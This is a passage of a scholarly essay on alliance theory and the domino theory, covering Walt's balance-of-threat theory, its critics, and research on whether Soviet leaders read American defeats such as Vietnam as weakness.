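Lind's wave also leaves out the states that moved away from the Soviet Union. Somalia had been Moscow's closest partner in the Horn of Africa and had given the Soviet navy a base at Berbera. When the Soviets backed Ethiopia, Somalia expelled Soviet advisers in November 1977, and in 1980 it agreed to let American forces use Berbera. The superpowers had in effect exchanged clients, and the Soviet Union gained the larger one, Ethiopia, which had about 35 million people.

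Egypt was a bigger loss for Moscow. President Anwar Sadat sent home about 15,000 Soviet military personnel in July 1972, while the United States was still withdrawing from Vietnam. He fought Israel with Soviet weapons the next year, then turned to Washington because only the Americans could persuade Israel to return the Sinai. He ended Egypt's friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in March 1976, less than a year after Saigon fell. Sadat wanted territory and was not balancing against a Soviet threat, and America's defeat in Vietnam did not make the United States less useful to him.

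China had quarreled with Moscow since around 1960, and the two countries fought along their border in 1969. Fearing a Soviet attack, Mao welcomed Nixon to Beijing in 1972, even though the United States was still bombing China's ally North Vietnam and was visibly losing the war. China kept moving closer to the United States after 1975 and established full diplomatic relations with it in January 1979. China had nearly a billion people, while the ten countries in the table had fewer than 100 million combined. Walt considers China's realignment the most significant change in the balance between the two coalitions since 1950.

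## Do threatened states resist the stronger side or join it?

Walt's study of Turkey, Iran, India and Pakistan covers only four countries. His main evidence that states rarely side with a power that threatens them is a larger survey of Middle Eastern alliances, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). Critics objected that his choice of cases made him likely to find resistance, that he overlooked what rulers fear at home, and that his conclusion did not fit Europe in the 1930s. Walt and his critics disagree partly because they use the word "bandwagoning" differently.

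### Three meanings of bandwagoning

Kenneth Waltz, who taught Walt, brought the term "bandwagoning" into alliance theory in 1979. He used it to mean joining the stronger coalition, and "balancing" to mean joining the weaker one. He expected states to balance. Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* quotes Waltz's claim that secondary states "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side that threatens them." But Waltz added the condition that the weaker coalition must be strong enough to discourage an attack.

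Walt kept the contrast but defined it by threat. For him, a state balances when it allies with others against the main threat to it, and bandwagons when it aligns with the source of that threat. He later added that a bandwagoning state makes unequal concessions, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates illegitimate conduct by its stronger partner.

Schweller thinks this describes surrender. In ordinary speech, people climb on a bandwagon because they expect it to win and hope to gain from it, as when delegates at an American party convention rush to back the likely nominee. Schweller therefore uses the word for joining the expected winner, often for gain. He thinks states bandwagon to get something they want, whereas they balance to keep what they already have.

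Italy's declaration of war on France in June 1940 shows how the definitions differ. The German army had already broken the French, so Italy was joining the stronger side, which is bandwagoning in Waltz's sense. It was also bandwagoning in Schweller's sense, because Mussolini expected Germany to win and wanted territory around the Mediterranean. Walt's definition fits less well because Italy did not join Germany mainly to be safe from it, although Walt cites the case as an example of bandwagoning to share the spoils.

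| Case | Waltz | Walt | Schweller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy joins Germany against France, 1940 | Bandwagoning | Unclear | Bandwagoning |
| Turkey joins NATO against the Soviet Union, 1952 | Bandwagoning | Balancing | Balancing |
| Jordan accepts Egypt's leadership under pressure, 1956 | Bandwagoning | Bandwagoning | Capitulation |

Like most American allies in the Cold War, Turkey was bandwagoning by Waltz's definition, because it sided with the stronger superpower, but balancing by Walt's, because it feared the Soviet Union more. Two scholars using these definitions could therefore count the same treaties and reach opposite conclusions about which behavior was more common.

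American leaders mostly feared that frightened governments would side with the communists, which is bandwagoning in Walt's sense. When Kennedy and Nixon spoke of communism as the wave of the future, they were describing something closer to bandwagoning in Schweller's sense.

### What makes a state threatening

In Walt's balance-of-threat theory, how threatening a state is depends on four things: its total power (including population, industry and armed forces), its proximity, its offensive capability (how well it can attack other countries' territory), and how aggressive its intentions appear to others. A strong country far away may therefore cause less alarm than a weaker one next door that is massing tanks on the border.

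Walt uses the two world wars to show that power alone does not explain which side states join. If states only wanted to offset German power, they should have stopped joining the coalitions against Germany once those coalitions were stronger. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia began with 27.9 percent of world industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left the war and the United States entered it, Germany's opponents had 51.7 percent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defense by roughly 4.5 to 1. Walt argues that Germany was weaker than its enemies combined, but its conduct made it more dangerous.

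The Cold War coalitions were lopsided too. By Walt's figures from the 1980s, the United States and its allies had more than three times the economic output of the Soviet Union and its allies, and nearly twice the population.

Walt gives no formula for combining the four components. He admits that a balance of threats would be hard to measure, but adds that a balance of power is too. Perceived intentions are the most difficult component. If a scholar concludes that a state looked aggressive because others allied against it, the theory cannot be proved wrong. A fair test needs evidence of what governments feared before they chose their allies.

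### Walt's survey of the Middle East

Walt's survey covers 36 alliances from 1955 to 1979, which involved 86 decisions by national governments. He counted any formal or informal arrangement for security cooperation as an alliance. For each decision, he used the historical record to judge what the government was responding to. He compared threats with three other possible causes: shared ideology, foreign aid, and one country's manipulation of another's politics through lobbying, propaganda or officials with divided loyalties. Another scholar might classify some of the decisions differently.

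Slantchev's (2001) summary, also titled *The Origins of Alliances*, reports that external threats were the most frequent cause of alliances and that states balanced far more often than they bandwagoned. Ideology had a modest effect, which weakened when a government's security was at risk. Aid and political manipulation had little effect by themselves.

Egypt under President Gamal Abdel Nasser illustrates Walt's argument. In 1955 Iraq joined the Baghdad Pact, an alliance with Britain and Turkey. Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the pact and sided with Egypt. Jordan was too vulnerable to resist Nasser, who used Arab nationalist feeling to intimidate it into accepting his leadership. In 1956 he nationalized the Suez Canal and survived an invasion by Britain, France and Israel.

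After Nasser's successes, Saudi Arabia and Jordan broke with him in 1957 and allied with Iraq against him, because Egypt now looked more dangerous to them than Iraq did. Fear of Nasser was not the only reason, since the United States was also offering aid to governments that opposed communism. Syria, by contrast, merged with Egypt in 1958, but it broke away in 1961.

Egypt found partners more easily after Nasser died in 1970. His successor, Anwar Sadat, stopped trying to dominate the Arab world, and Egypt and Syria formed an effective alliance against Israel for the 1973 war. Walt's theory explains this as a change in Egypt's apparent intentions. But Egypt was also weaker after its defeat by Israel in 1967, so the effect of intentions is hard to isolate.

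Walt's most useful finding for the domino theory is that Middle Eastern governments paid little attention to the global balance between the superpowers and chose allies mainly because of threats from one another. A Jordanian king worried about Egypt had little reason to change sides when South Vietnam fell.

The survey's 86 decisions are not independent tests, because the same governments appear repeatedly and one government's choice affected the others. *Unity in Action* also argues that Walt makes too much of the choice between balancing and bandwagoning. It applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of states whose dealings vary together, to databases of international events from 1948 to 1993. It concludes that Arab alignments against Israel owed more to ideology than Walt allows. If so, some of what he counted as balancing was partly solidarity, but it still was not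 bandwagoning.

### When Walt expects states to give in

Walt does not claim that states always resist. He gives three conditions that make bandwagoning more likely.

Walt identified three conditions that make a state more likely to join the power threatening it. The first is weakness, because a small state may add too little to a defensive coalition to affect the result, while its resistance could still provoke the threatening power. The second is a lack of allies, since a government that has to resist alone may prefer to make terms. The third is a war whose outcome looks settled. Balancing may deter an aggressor before a war or help defeat it early in one, but once the aggressor has clearly won, a state that joins the losing side only shares in the defeat. Walt also found that governments that gave in hoped the threatening power would then become less aggressive.

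These conditions give domino theorists a better argument than the survey's overall result suggests. Most of the countries they worried about were weak, and an American defeat could persuade all of them at once that they no longer had a useful ally. Walt's survey covers a period in which both superpowers were competing for allies in the Middle East, so a threatened government there could usually find a protector. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what such governments would have done if one superpower had withdrawn from the region.

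Walt nevertheless concluded that the United States should not worry much about its allies defecting. Most countries were already inclined to side with it because it was far away and seemed less threatening than the Soviet Union. He even thought that slightly less American credibility might help, since allies who are certain of protection have less reason to pay for their own defense. But this argument works only for small doubts, because an ally that is sure no help is coming may decide that defending itself is pointless.

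### Schweller's objection

Schweller accepts that Walt's evidence supports his main claims about threatened states. His objection concerns the states that Walt did not study, and it has four steps:

1. Walt defines both balancing and bandwagoning as responses to a significant external threat.
2. A state that faces no such threat can therefore do neither, and does not count for or against his theory.
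3. All the states in the two regions Walt studied faced external threats throughout the period.
4. His results therefore leave out states that join a rising power because they want territory or status.

Walt's theory therefore explains how states respond to threats, which is narrower than a theory of alliances. Schweller compares threatened states to people in a burning house, an image he takes from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers. Nearly everyone will run for the exits, but we learn little from that about what people do when there is no fire. A harder test of balancing would be whether states oppose an aggressor that is not yet threatening them.

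Many European states have bandwagoned for profit. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France bought support from most of the powers that had opposed him. He promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary. He also won over Sweden and paid many of the German princes. Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg later joined Napoleon willingly, and he enlarged them with land taken from smaller German states.

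Some of Schweller's examples combine reward with force. Tsar Alexander I allied with Napoleon in 1807 and received promises of territory, but only after Napoleon had crushed his army at Friedland. Schweller also picks cases in which states joined the stronger side, without counting the states that refused. His evidence shows that bandwagoning for profit was a regular part of European politics, but not that it was more common than balancing.

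He proposes an alternative theory, which he calls *balance of interests*. Let *x* be the cost a state will pay to gain more, and *y* the cost it will pay to defend what it already has. Its interest is then:

*x* − *y*

If the result is positive, the state is dissatisfied and will be drawn to a rising power that wants to overturn the existing order. If it is negative, the state is satisfied and will join the defenders of that order, even when those defenders are the stronger side. Scholars cannot observe *x* and *y* directly, so they have to estimate them from what governments say and do.

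How much does this weaken the case against the domino theory? Some invented numbers help to separate the issues. Imagine 100 alliance decisions, in each of which the threatening or rising power is also the stronger side:

| Type of state | Decisions | Joins the stronger side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened, with an ally available | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Threatened, with no ally available | 10 | 6 | 60% |
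| Not threatened | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| All states | 100 | 40 | 40% |

A survey of the 60 threatened states would find that 10 of them, or 17 percent, joined the stronger side. Schweller would be right that this is much lower than the 40 percent for all states, but the difference comes entirely from states that were not threatened. The domino theorists were talking about frightened allies, so 17 percent is a better guide to how those allies would behave than 40 percent.

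The second row of the table is a greater problem for Walt. If a defeat leaves allies believing that they have no protector, the 60 percent figure applies to them, and a survey made up mostly of states with protectors would not show this. An American defeat would therefore move many allies from the first row to the second only if it greatly weakened their confidence in American help.

Schweller's theory does not predict widespread bandwagoning with the Soviet Union either, because countries such as Britain, the Netherlands and Japan probably had more to lose from a Soviet victory than to gain. The theory works better for dissatisfied states such as Egypt and Somalia, which chose their patrons with territory in mind.

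Schweller comes closest to the domino theory when he writes about states that join what they take to be the wave of the future. He claims that many poor countries saw communism this way during the Cold War, and that *Sputnik*, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, caused more dominoes to fall than Soviet military pressure ever could. But he does not say which countries fell because of *Sputnik*. He also quotes the diplomat George Kennan, who observed in 1947 that some people joined the communist movement mainly because they thought it was "the coming thing." Kennan was describing individuals, though, and their joining changes a country's side only if they can take over its government or force it to change course.

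### Rulers with enemies at home

Walt usually treats a state as a single actor that wants to survive. The political scientist Deborah Larson argues that rulers want above all to stay in power, which may lead them to choose differently than a state seeking survival would. She points out that countries in similar positions often respond to a threat in opposite ways. Some weak states balance and some strong ones bandwagon, which is hard to explain with Walt's theory. She looks for the cause in the strength of a state's institutions and the legitimacy of its rulers.

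According to Larson, aligning with a threatening great power can help a weak regime survive. The great power may stop supporting rebels against the regime, and local rivals may lose their foreign backing and much of their appeal. The regime may also receive economic aid, and it may look invincible because it shares in its patron's victories. A ruler who could otherwise face a coup may accept a loss of independence in return for these benefits.

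According to Schweller, Walt replies that his theory already covers these cases. Walt counts political cohesion as part of a state's power, so he considers a country with illegitimate leaders or feeble institutions weak, and he expects weak states to bandwagon more often. This is a fair reply about which states will bandwagon, but it concedes much of Larson's point about why they do. A government with a large army may still give in because it fears its own people, and an analyst who counted only soldiers and factories would miss this.

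Leaders in the Third World, the poorer countries outside the two main blocs, often faced enemies at home who were more dangerous than any foreign army. The political scientist Steven David thinks such leaders may appease a superpower so that it stops helping their domestic enemies. He calls this *omnibalancing* because the leaders weigh every threat to their rule, internal as well as external. Thailand's approach to China in 1975 resembles it, since Beijing was backing the Thai insurgents.

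Omnibalancing is compatible with Walt's idea that actors resist whatever threatens them most, if the actor is the ruler rather than the country. But it makes alliances harder for outsiders to interpret. Officials in Washington might conclude that a government befriending a communist power was joining the winning side, when it was really trying to cut off outside support for its own rebels.

A third group of critics emphasizes money and weapons. Jack Levy and Michael Barnett argue that Third World leaders ally with great powers to get resources for use against enemies at home as well as abroad. Walt tested the effect of aid in the Middle East and found that by itself it had little influence on alignment. Recipients could usually turn to the other superpower, and they cared more than their patrons about the issues in dispute, so they bargained harder. Rulers who already wanted an ally may still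 have preferred a generous one.

### Europe in the 1930s

Britain and France spent years making concessions to Hitler, even though Walt's theory would strongly predict that they would balance against him. Nazi Germany was powerful, close to its victims and rearming quickly, and Hitler had made his aims public. Robert Kaufman argues that Britain and France were slow to balance because they were democracies, whose politics delay balancing and make it less effective.

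Walt replies that Hitler's intentions were still ambiguous before the Munich agreement of September 1938. In March 1939 Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands, a move Hitler could not justify as uniting Germans. The democracies then responded vigorously, and by the end of the month Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence. The timing supports Walt, but Kaufman is right that Hitler had given many earlier warnings. A theory based on perceived threats is little help in predicting how long governments will take to perceive them.

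Slow balancing is also different from bandwagoning. Britain and France were slow to oppose Germany in the 1930s, but they did not join it. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) describes their behavior as *buck-passing*, or leaving other countries to bear the cost of stopping an aggressor. When Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was an occasion for Britain to take the lead. Christensen and Snyder think both countries overestimated the advantages of defense. A country that expects its ally to hold out for a long time behind fortifications sees little danger in letting it fight first.

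Buck-passing was less of a danger in the Cold War. Waltz argued that it is typical of a world with several great powers, where each can hope that another will act. With only two superpowers, no ally could have confronted the Soviet Union in place of the United States. The American leaders who compared Vietnam to Munich were therefore drawing on the 1930s, when the great powers faced different incentives.

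The behavior of Germany's smaller neighbors fits Walt's thesis less well. Savic and Shirkey (2017), in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, find that the small states of East Central Europe responded with a mixture of bandwagoning and *hiding*. They use hiding to mean that a government recognizes a threat and deliberately does nothing about it, perhaps because it hopes the threat will pass or thinks that both resisting and joining would be too dangerous. A review essay on Walt's work, *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), states that the diplomatic history of the 1930s does not support his thesis, though it adds that the decade was hardly typical.

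The small states also had different motives. Hungary wanted back the territory it had lost after the First World War. A German-Italian arbitration gave it part of Czechoslovakia after Munich, and Hitler let it take more in March 1939. Hungary joined Germany's Anti-Comintern Pact in February 1939 and left the League of Nations that April. Hungary was bandwagoning for profit, so its case is little evidence of how frightened allies behave.

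Romania fits the domino theory more closely, because its government changed sides soon after its protector lost a war. It had been aligned with France, and in April 1939 Britain and France guaranteed its independence. After France collapsed in June 1940, Romania renounced the guarantee, turned to Germany for protection and joined the Axis alliance that November.

But Germany occupied much of France in June 1940, so France could no longer help anyone. The Soviet Union also seized part of Romania that month, which gave the Romanians another reason to look for a strong patron. The United States in 1975 had lost a distant war and some of its reputation, but it still had its army, navy and nuclear weapons. Romania shows that a small state may join a dangerous power when its protector is destroyed. It is weaker evidence of what a small state will do when its protector chooses to abandon another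 country.

### Evidence from five centuries

In *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005), Jack Levy and William Thompson examined whether European great powers formed alliances against the strongest land power among them. The great powers tended to do so when the leader had about a third or more of their combined military capabilities, but showed no consistent tendency to balance below that level. This suggests that great powers tolerate a moderately strong leader and unite only when one threatens to dominate.

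A later study of the last five centuries, *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010), found that states balanced much less often against the leading global sea power than against leading land powers. As power became more concentrated in the global system, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

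The results for land and sea powers fit the Cold War well because the Soviet Union was a land power and the United States a sea power. They imply that a Soviet gain would tend to unite other great powers against Moscow, while American strength would not unite them against Washington. Alliances with the leading sea power would count as bandwagoning in Waltz's sense, but in Walt's sense only if that power was also the main threat.

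Kevin Sweeney and Paul Fritz found less support for balancing in *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (2004), a study of alliances among great powers since 1816. These states joined the stronger side at least as often as the weaker one. Shared interests helped explain who allied with whom, which supports Schweller's emphasis on political goals. But Sweeney and Fritz were testing a claim about power, so when a great power joins a stronger partner against a more dangerous enemy, they count it as bandwagoning, while Walt would count it as balancing.

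William Wohlforth and eight colleagues looked beyond modern Europe in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), using eight case studies that cover more than 2,000 years. They found no general tendency for international systems to remain balanced. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin had conquered all its main rivals by 221 BC. The threatened states often failed to cooperate, because each hoped that others would do the fighting or was unsure where the danger lay.

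The rise of empires is strong evidence that balancing sometimes fails, but weak evidence for bandwagoning, because a conqueror can defeat its neighbors one by one even if they all resist. The domino theory depends on governments changing sides, which an empire's rise does not by itself show.

The two statistical projects also deal with great powers, while most of the dominoes were small countries. A country such as Laos, unlike a great power, could not hope to change the outcome by resisting. Walt's regional studies use less systematic samples, but they remain more relevant to small states in the Cold War than tests that cover longer periods.

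### When each response is likelier

A government first considers whether it wants to preserve its position or improve it. Whether it resists the stronger side or joins it then depends on the help it can get, how the war is going and its enemies at home.

| Circumstance | Balancing is likelier | Joining the stronger or threatening side is likelier |
|---|---|---|
| What the state wants | To keep what it has | To gain territory, money or status |
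| Its own strength | Enough to affect the outcome | Too little to matter |
| Allies | Able and willing to help | Absent or destroyed |
| State of the conflict | Peacetime, or a war still in doubt | A war that one side has clearly won |
| Main danger to the ruler | The threatening power itself | Domestic enemies whom that power could help or abandon |
| Apparent aims of the stronger side | Conquest | Limited demands, or rewards for joining |

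The last row depends partly on how the stronger side behaves. Schweller thinks that Napoleon and Hitler did the most to create the coalitions that beat them, because they attacked states that were willing to cooperate with them. When a power attacks its partners, other governments learn that joining it will not keep them safe.

Even when several conditions favor joining the stronger side, governments have other choices. Finland, for example, deferred to Moscow without joining the Soviet bloc. Walt later treated balancing and bandwagoning as ideal types that real behavior approximates, and he advised states to stay on cordial terms with the side they were balancing against. A small country that has lost faith in its protector is therefore more likely to seek better relations with the threatening power than to become its ally, unless that power can force it into an alliance.

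## Did rivals and allies read American defeats as weakness?

A defeat elsewhere will cost a protector a small country's trust only if that country sees the protector's conduct there as a guide to how it will be treated itself. Similarly, a distant victory will embolden a rival only if the rival takes it as a guide to what the protector will do elsewhere. American leaders assumed that both allies and rivals would reason this way.

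*Resolve* is a state's willingness to risk war or accept other losses to get what it wants. A state's *reputation for resolve* is what others infer about that willingness from its past conduct. Credibility depends only partly on reputation. Whatever the United States had done in Saigon, its promise to defend West Berlin could be believable because it had troops in the city and a great deal to lose.

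Allies and rivals may also react in opposite ways. A West German official might be relieved that the United States had stopped using up its army in Indochina, while a Soviet official might see the same withdrawal as an opportunity.

### Soviet lessons from American losses

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the best-known theory of why rivals might read American defeats as weakness. In the strong version of his argument, American commitments are connected, so failing to answer a Soviet probe in one region invites bolder probes in others. President Truman had already said in 1950 that failing to respond in Korea "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere."

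In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), the political scientist Ted Hopf tested this argument on six cases he counts as Soviet gains (Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua) and three he counts as losses (Ghana in 1966, the Middle East from 1967 to 1980, and Grenada in 1983). He examined what Soviet leaders and commentators said about each case to see what they expected the United States to do next, in the same region and elsewhere. If Schelling was right, they should have inferred American weakness from the gains and firmness from the losses.

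Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not treat American conduct in these places as a guide to what Washington would do in Europe or East Asia. According to an essay quoted in The Dish's *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (2013), he also found that Soviet officials were surprised Americans had sacrificed so much for Vietnam, which they thought hardly mattered to American interests, and did not think the United States irresolute for leaving.

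The Soviet losses fit the theory just as poorly. The United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and removed its left-wing government. Hopf concludes that Soviet leaders learned less about Latin America from the invasion than they learned about the Middle East from American aid and diplomacy, with which Washington won over Egypt without fighting anyone. Under the theory, the invasion should have been an ideal lesson in resolve. In the title of his chapter on Grenada, Hopf calls the operation "unnecessary and inferior" as a deterrent.

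Hopf's main finding concerns Europe and East Asia, so Soviet observers could still have concluded that the United States was less likely to fight in the Third World, even while expecting it to fight for Germany or Japan. Some seem to have done so. Papp's late-1970s essay *Toward an Estimate of the Soviet Worldview* lists "apparent U.S. retrenchment following Vietnam" among the openings that Moscow saw for expanding its influence, along with economic stagnation in the capitalist countries and a military balance that no longer heavily favored the West.

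According to Papp, Soviet commentators attributed American restraint to Soviet military strength. They divided Western politicians into "realistic" ones, who accepted that this strength had made adventures abroad too dangerous, and "unrealistic" ones. In this account, Nixon had become a realist because Soviet forces had grown, and the same realism reduced American "adventurism" in Vietnam and later kept the United States from intervening in Angola. The unrealistic faction had lost standing because of the Vietnam War but could return to power, which gave Moscow a reason to keep building up its forces.

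This explanation is based on Soviet power and has little bearing on whether Americans lacked the will to fight. A Soviet planner who believed it might still have been bolder in Africa. But he would have had no reason to expect the United States to retreat where the local balance of forces was less favorable to Moscow, and he would have worried that the next president might be less realistic.

Other scholars think Soviet leaders did see weakness. John Orme argued in 1992 that in several cases they inferred a lack of American resolve because Washington had not responded more forcefully to earlier challenges. But Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* (2021) notes that even after Vietnam, Soviet officials did not all believe that American credibility was shattered or that the United States would not fight for its core interests.

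### Counting lessons in the Soviet press

William Zimmerman and Robert Axelrod counted how often Soviet publications drew different lessons from the Vietnam War. For *The “Lessons” of Vietnam and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1981), coders read eleven Soviet newspapers and eight journals and recorded every statement that presented something as a lesson of the war. The newspaper issues dated from December 13, 1972, to the end of February 1973, a period that included the American Christmas bombing of Hanoi and the Paris agreement under which American troops left. The coders recorded 1,585 citations of more than 70 different lessons.

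One coder working alone found about 86 percent of the lessons in a text. If two coders missed things independently, the second would catch 86 percent of what the first had overlooked:

0.86 + (0.86 × 0.14) ≈ 0.98

But people tend to overlook the same passages. Even if the second coder caught only half of the passages the first missed, the two together still found 93 percent.

Zimmerman and Axelrod found what they call a reverse domino theory, a mirror image of the American one, in only two of the 1,585 citations. A much more common lesson was that the Vietnamese had won through will and courage, which every publication repeated so often that it had become almost a ritual. Zimmerman and Axelrod also found that the most common Soviet lessons differed from those Americans drew, and that Soviet leaders would not have learned from them about the dangers of sending troops into Afghanistan. They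 suspected that the thinking behind the two reverse-domino citations may even have added to the arguments for going in.

The count comes from 1973, when the United States withdrew its own forces, two years before Saigon fell. Soviet writers were then responding to an American compromise, and some may have drawn harsher conclusions in 1975. The coding also records what journalists thought worth printing and does not measure how strongly any Soviet leader believed it.

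### Public words and private beliefs

Soviet newspapers were censored and Soviet leaders gave speeches for a purpose, which could bias this evidence in either direction. Propagandists had good reason to describe the United States as a declining power, so their failure to predict an American retreat from Europe may mean that few of them expected one. But in 1973 Soviet leaders were also pursuing détente, a relaxation of tension with the West that promised arms agreements and trade. Gloating about American weakness would have helped the opponents of détente in Washington, so an editor might have cut such remarks even if everyone in the Kremlin agreed with them.

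Soviet newspapers sometimes disagreed with each other. When China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, a commentator in the government newspaper *Izvestia* thought it was probably true that the Americans had tried to talk Beijing out of the attack. The next day, a colonel wrote in the army newspaper *Krasnaia zvezda* that not even the American press believed this. Zimmerman and Axelrod found similar variation in the lessons that Soviet publications drew from Vietnam, and could place the publications on a scale from left to right. Many of these publications belonged to particular institutions, so their differences probably reflect differences within the Soviet leadership and bureaucracy. This makes the press better evidence than a uniform party line would be. But Papp warned that Western analysts knew too little about how Soviet leaders made policy to say how far the official worldview drove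 their actions.

Private records that have since become available show that in March 1979 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed whether to send troops to rescue the communist government of Afghanistan. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko objected that an intervention would undo years of work on détente and benefit China. That December the leadership changed its mind and sent troops, partly because it feared that the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, would turn to the Americans. These discussions suggest that Soviet leaders still saw the United States as a serious rival after its defeat in Vietnam. However, they concern only one decision, about a country on the Soviet border, and they do not show what encouraged Moscow to fly weapons to Angola four years earlier.

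American officials had also misjudged China in this way. During the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson feared that the Chinese thought the United States was too weak to make a stand. According to the essay quoted by The Dish, Mao believed the Americans intended to destroy his revolution, perhaps with nuclear weapons. A further show of toughness would have confirmed his fear.

### Mercer and Press on why retreats are forgotten

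Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) offers a psychological reason why backing down may do little harm. People can attribute an act to character or to circumstances, and only explanations based on character create a reputation. Mercer argues that observers attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. Because they welcome a rival's retreat, they assume that circumstances forced it.

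| Whose conduct | Stands firm | Backs down |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary's | Unwelcome, so observers credit character; a reputation for resolve can form | Welcome, so observers credit circumstances; no reputation for weakness |
| An ally's | Welcome, so observers credit circumstances; no reputation for resolve | Unwelcome, so observers blame character; a reputation for weakness can form |

On this theory, Moscow should have explained the American withdrawal from Vietnam by circumstances, which fits the Soviet claim that Soviet strength had forced it. But allies such as the Philippines and Thailand could have concluded that Americans were unreliable by nature. For a reputation to form, Mercer argues, observers must also expect the same behavior under different conditions, and an ally might well have thought that Washington would treat Europe differently from Indochina.

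Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He argues that in a dangerous crisis, leaders judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to make it worthwhile. In his view, they do not rely on the other side's past behavior, because the present situation gives them better information and a mistake could be fatal.

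The Berlin crises are a good test of his argument. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. He let the deadline pass, then issued another in 1961 and let that pass too. By October 1962, when the Americans discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, Khrushchev should have had a very poor reputation for carrying out threats. Yet President Kennedy and his advisers worried throughout the missile crisis that he would retaliate by seizing Berlin. They focused on the Soviet forces surrounding the city and gave little weight to his earlier bluffs.

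Press's other main case is Nazi Germany, where the familiar evidence supports reputation theory. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that his enemies were "little worms" and that he had seen them at Munich. He had watched Britain and France back down there and expected them to do it again. But in the same speech he said that Britain could send at most three divisions to the continent, and Press finds that German leaders in these years argued mainly about military strength. Still, the "little worms" remark shows that at least one leader reasoned as reputation theory predicts.

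### Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's reply

Hopf, Mercer and Press all studied what leaders said. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that this method can miss the effects of reputation even when they are large.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo first object to treating reputation and interests as rival explanations. Leaders can't observe how much another government cares about an island or a treaty, so they judge this partly from its past behavior. Leaders who concluded from an earlier crisis that an opponent cares little may later say only that its interests are weak, without mentioning the crisis. A historian reading the minutes would then record a judgment about interests and miss the reputation behind it. Press acknowledged this possibility, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think he paid it too little attention in his case studies. *Fighting for Credibility*, a study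 of American conflicts from the Gulf War to Syria, similarly faults Hopf, Mercer and Press for neglecting how adversaries learn about each other.

The second objection is that reputation should matter most before a crisis, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute. Leaders already know an opponent's record when a crisis begins, so during it they concentrate on new information, such as troop movements and messages from negotiators. Historians who study only crises will miss the cases in which a good reputation deterred a challenge.

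A study that begins with a crisis can miss the influence of earlier retreats, as Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands shows. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had bargained rather than fought over colonial questions ever since the Suez crisis of 1956. Most recently it had given up Rhodesia, where 600,000 British subjects lived. The ruling generals concluded that Britain would not use force to recover a few remote islands. They discussed this history before the invasion, so a study that began with the landing would find Argentines saying that Britain did not care enough to fight, but no direct evidence of why they thought so.

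The objection also weakens Mercer's argument. Even if Soviet leaders attributed American restraint to circumstances, those circumstances might still be present in the next dispute, as Soviet military strength would be after Angola.

Formal models make the logic more exact, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a defender's losses from fighting would be between 0 and 100, and a challenger thinks every value equally likely, so its best guess is 50. The challenger demands something worth 40 to the defender. The defender will refuse if its losses from fighting would be below 40 and give way if they would be above 40. If it gives way, the challenger learns that those losses would be between 40 and 100, and its best guess rises to 70. If it refuses, the best guess falls to 20. The challenger can demand more next time after a concession and should demand less after a refusal.

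The example leaves out defenders who fight only to look tough. It also depends on the next fight taking roughly as many lives and as much money. If defending Saigon would take far more of both than it was worth to the United States, and defending Tokyo would not, a retreat from Saigon would be little evidence of whether the United States would defend Tokyo.

### Measuring the penalty for backing down

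Earlier statistical studies had mixed results. Paul Huth and several coauthors repeatedly found that states that had been conciliatory fared worse in later dealings with the same adversary, but they often found that states that had bullied did too. Joseph Grieco found that countries that had failed to use force were more likely to face a new challenge from the same opponent, while countries that had suffered a defeat were less likely to. Vesna Danilovic found that a great power's interests in a dispute predicted successful deterrence better than its reputation did.

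Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to open war. For every pair of countries in every year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other. Who started it matters because leaders who have backed down sometimes start disputes to repair their image. Their example is the Ford administration's forceful response to Cambodia's seizure of the *Mayaguez* in 1975.

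They coded a country as having a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force. The score was 1 the following year and fell by 0.1 each year, reaching zero after a decade. They coded a country as having a good reputation if it used force and achieved its full aims. They left out stalemates and compromises because observers might reasonably read those either way.

As a check, they also built a single score from all of a country's disputes in the previous ten years. Each dispute gets a weight *w* of 1 minus one-tenth for every year that has passed. The score is:

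(sum of *w* for disputes where it backed down − sum of *w* for disputes it fought and won) / (sum of *w* for all its disputes)

If a country backed down last year, won a fight five years ago and reached a stalemate eight years ago, those outcomes get weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Its score is (0.9 − 0.5) / 1.6 = 0.25, a mildly bad reputation on a scale from −1 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
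|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not yielding in ten years | More than 2.5 times as likely |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country had been in | More than twice as likely |
| The same, counting only challengers that it had not yielded to | About 60 percent more likely |
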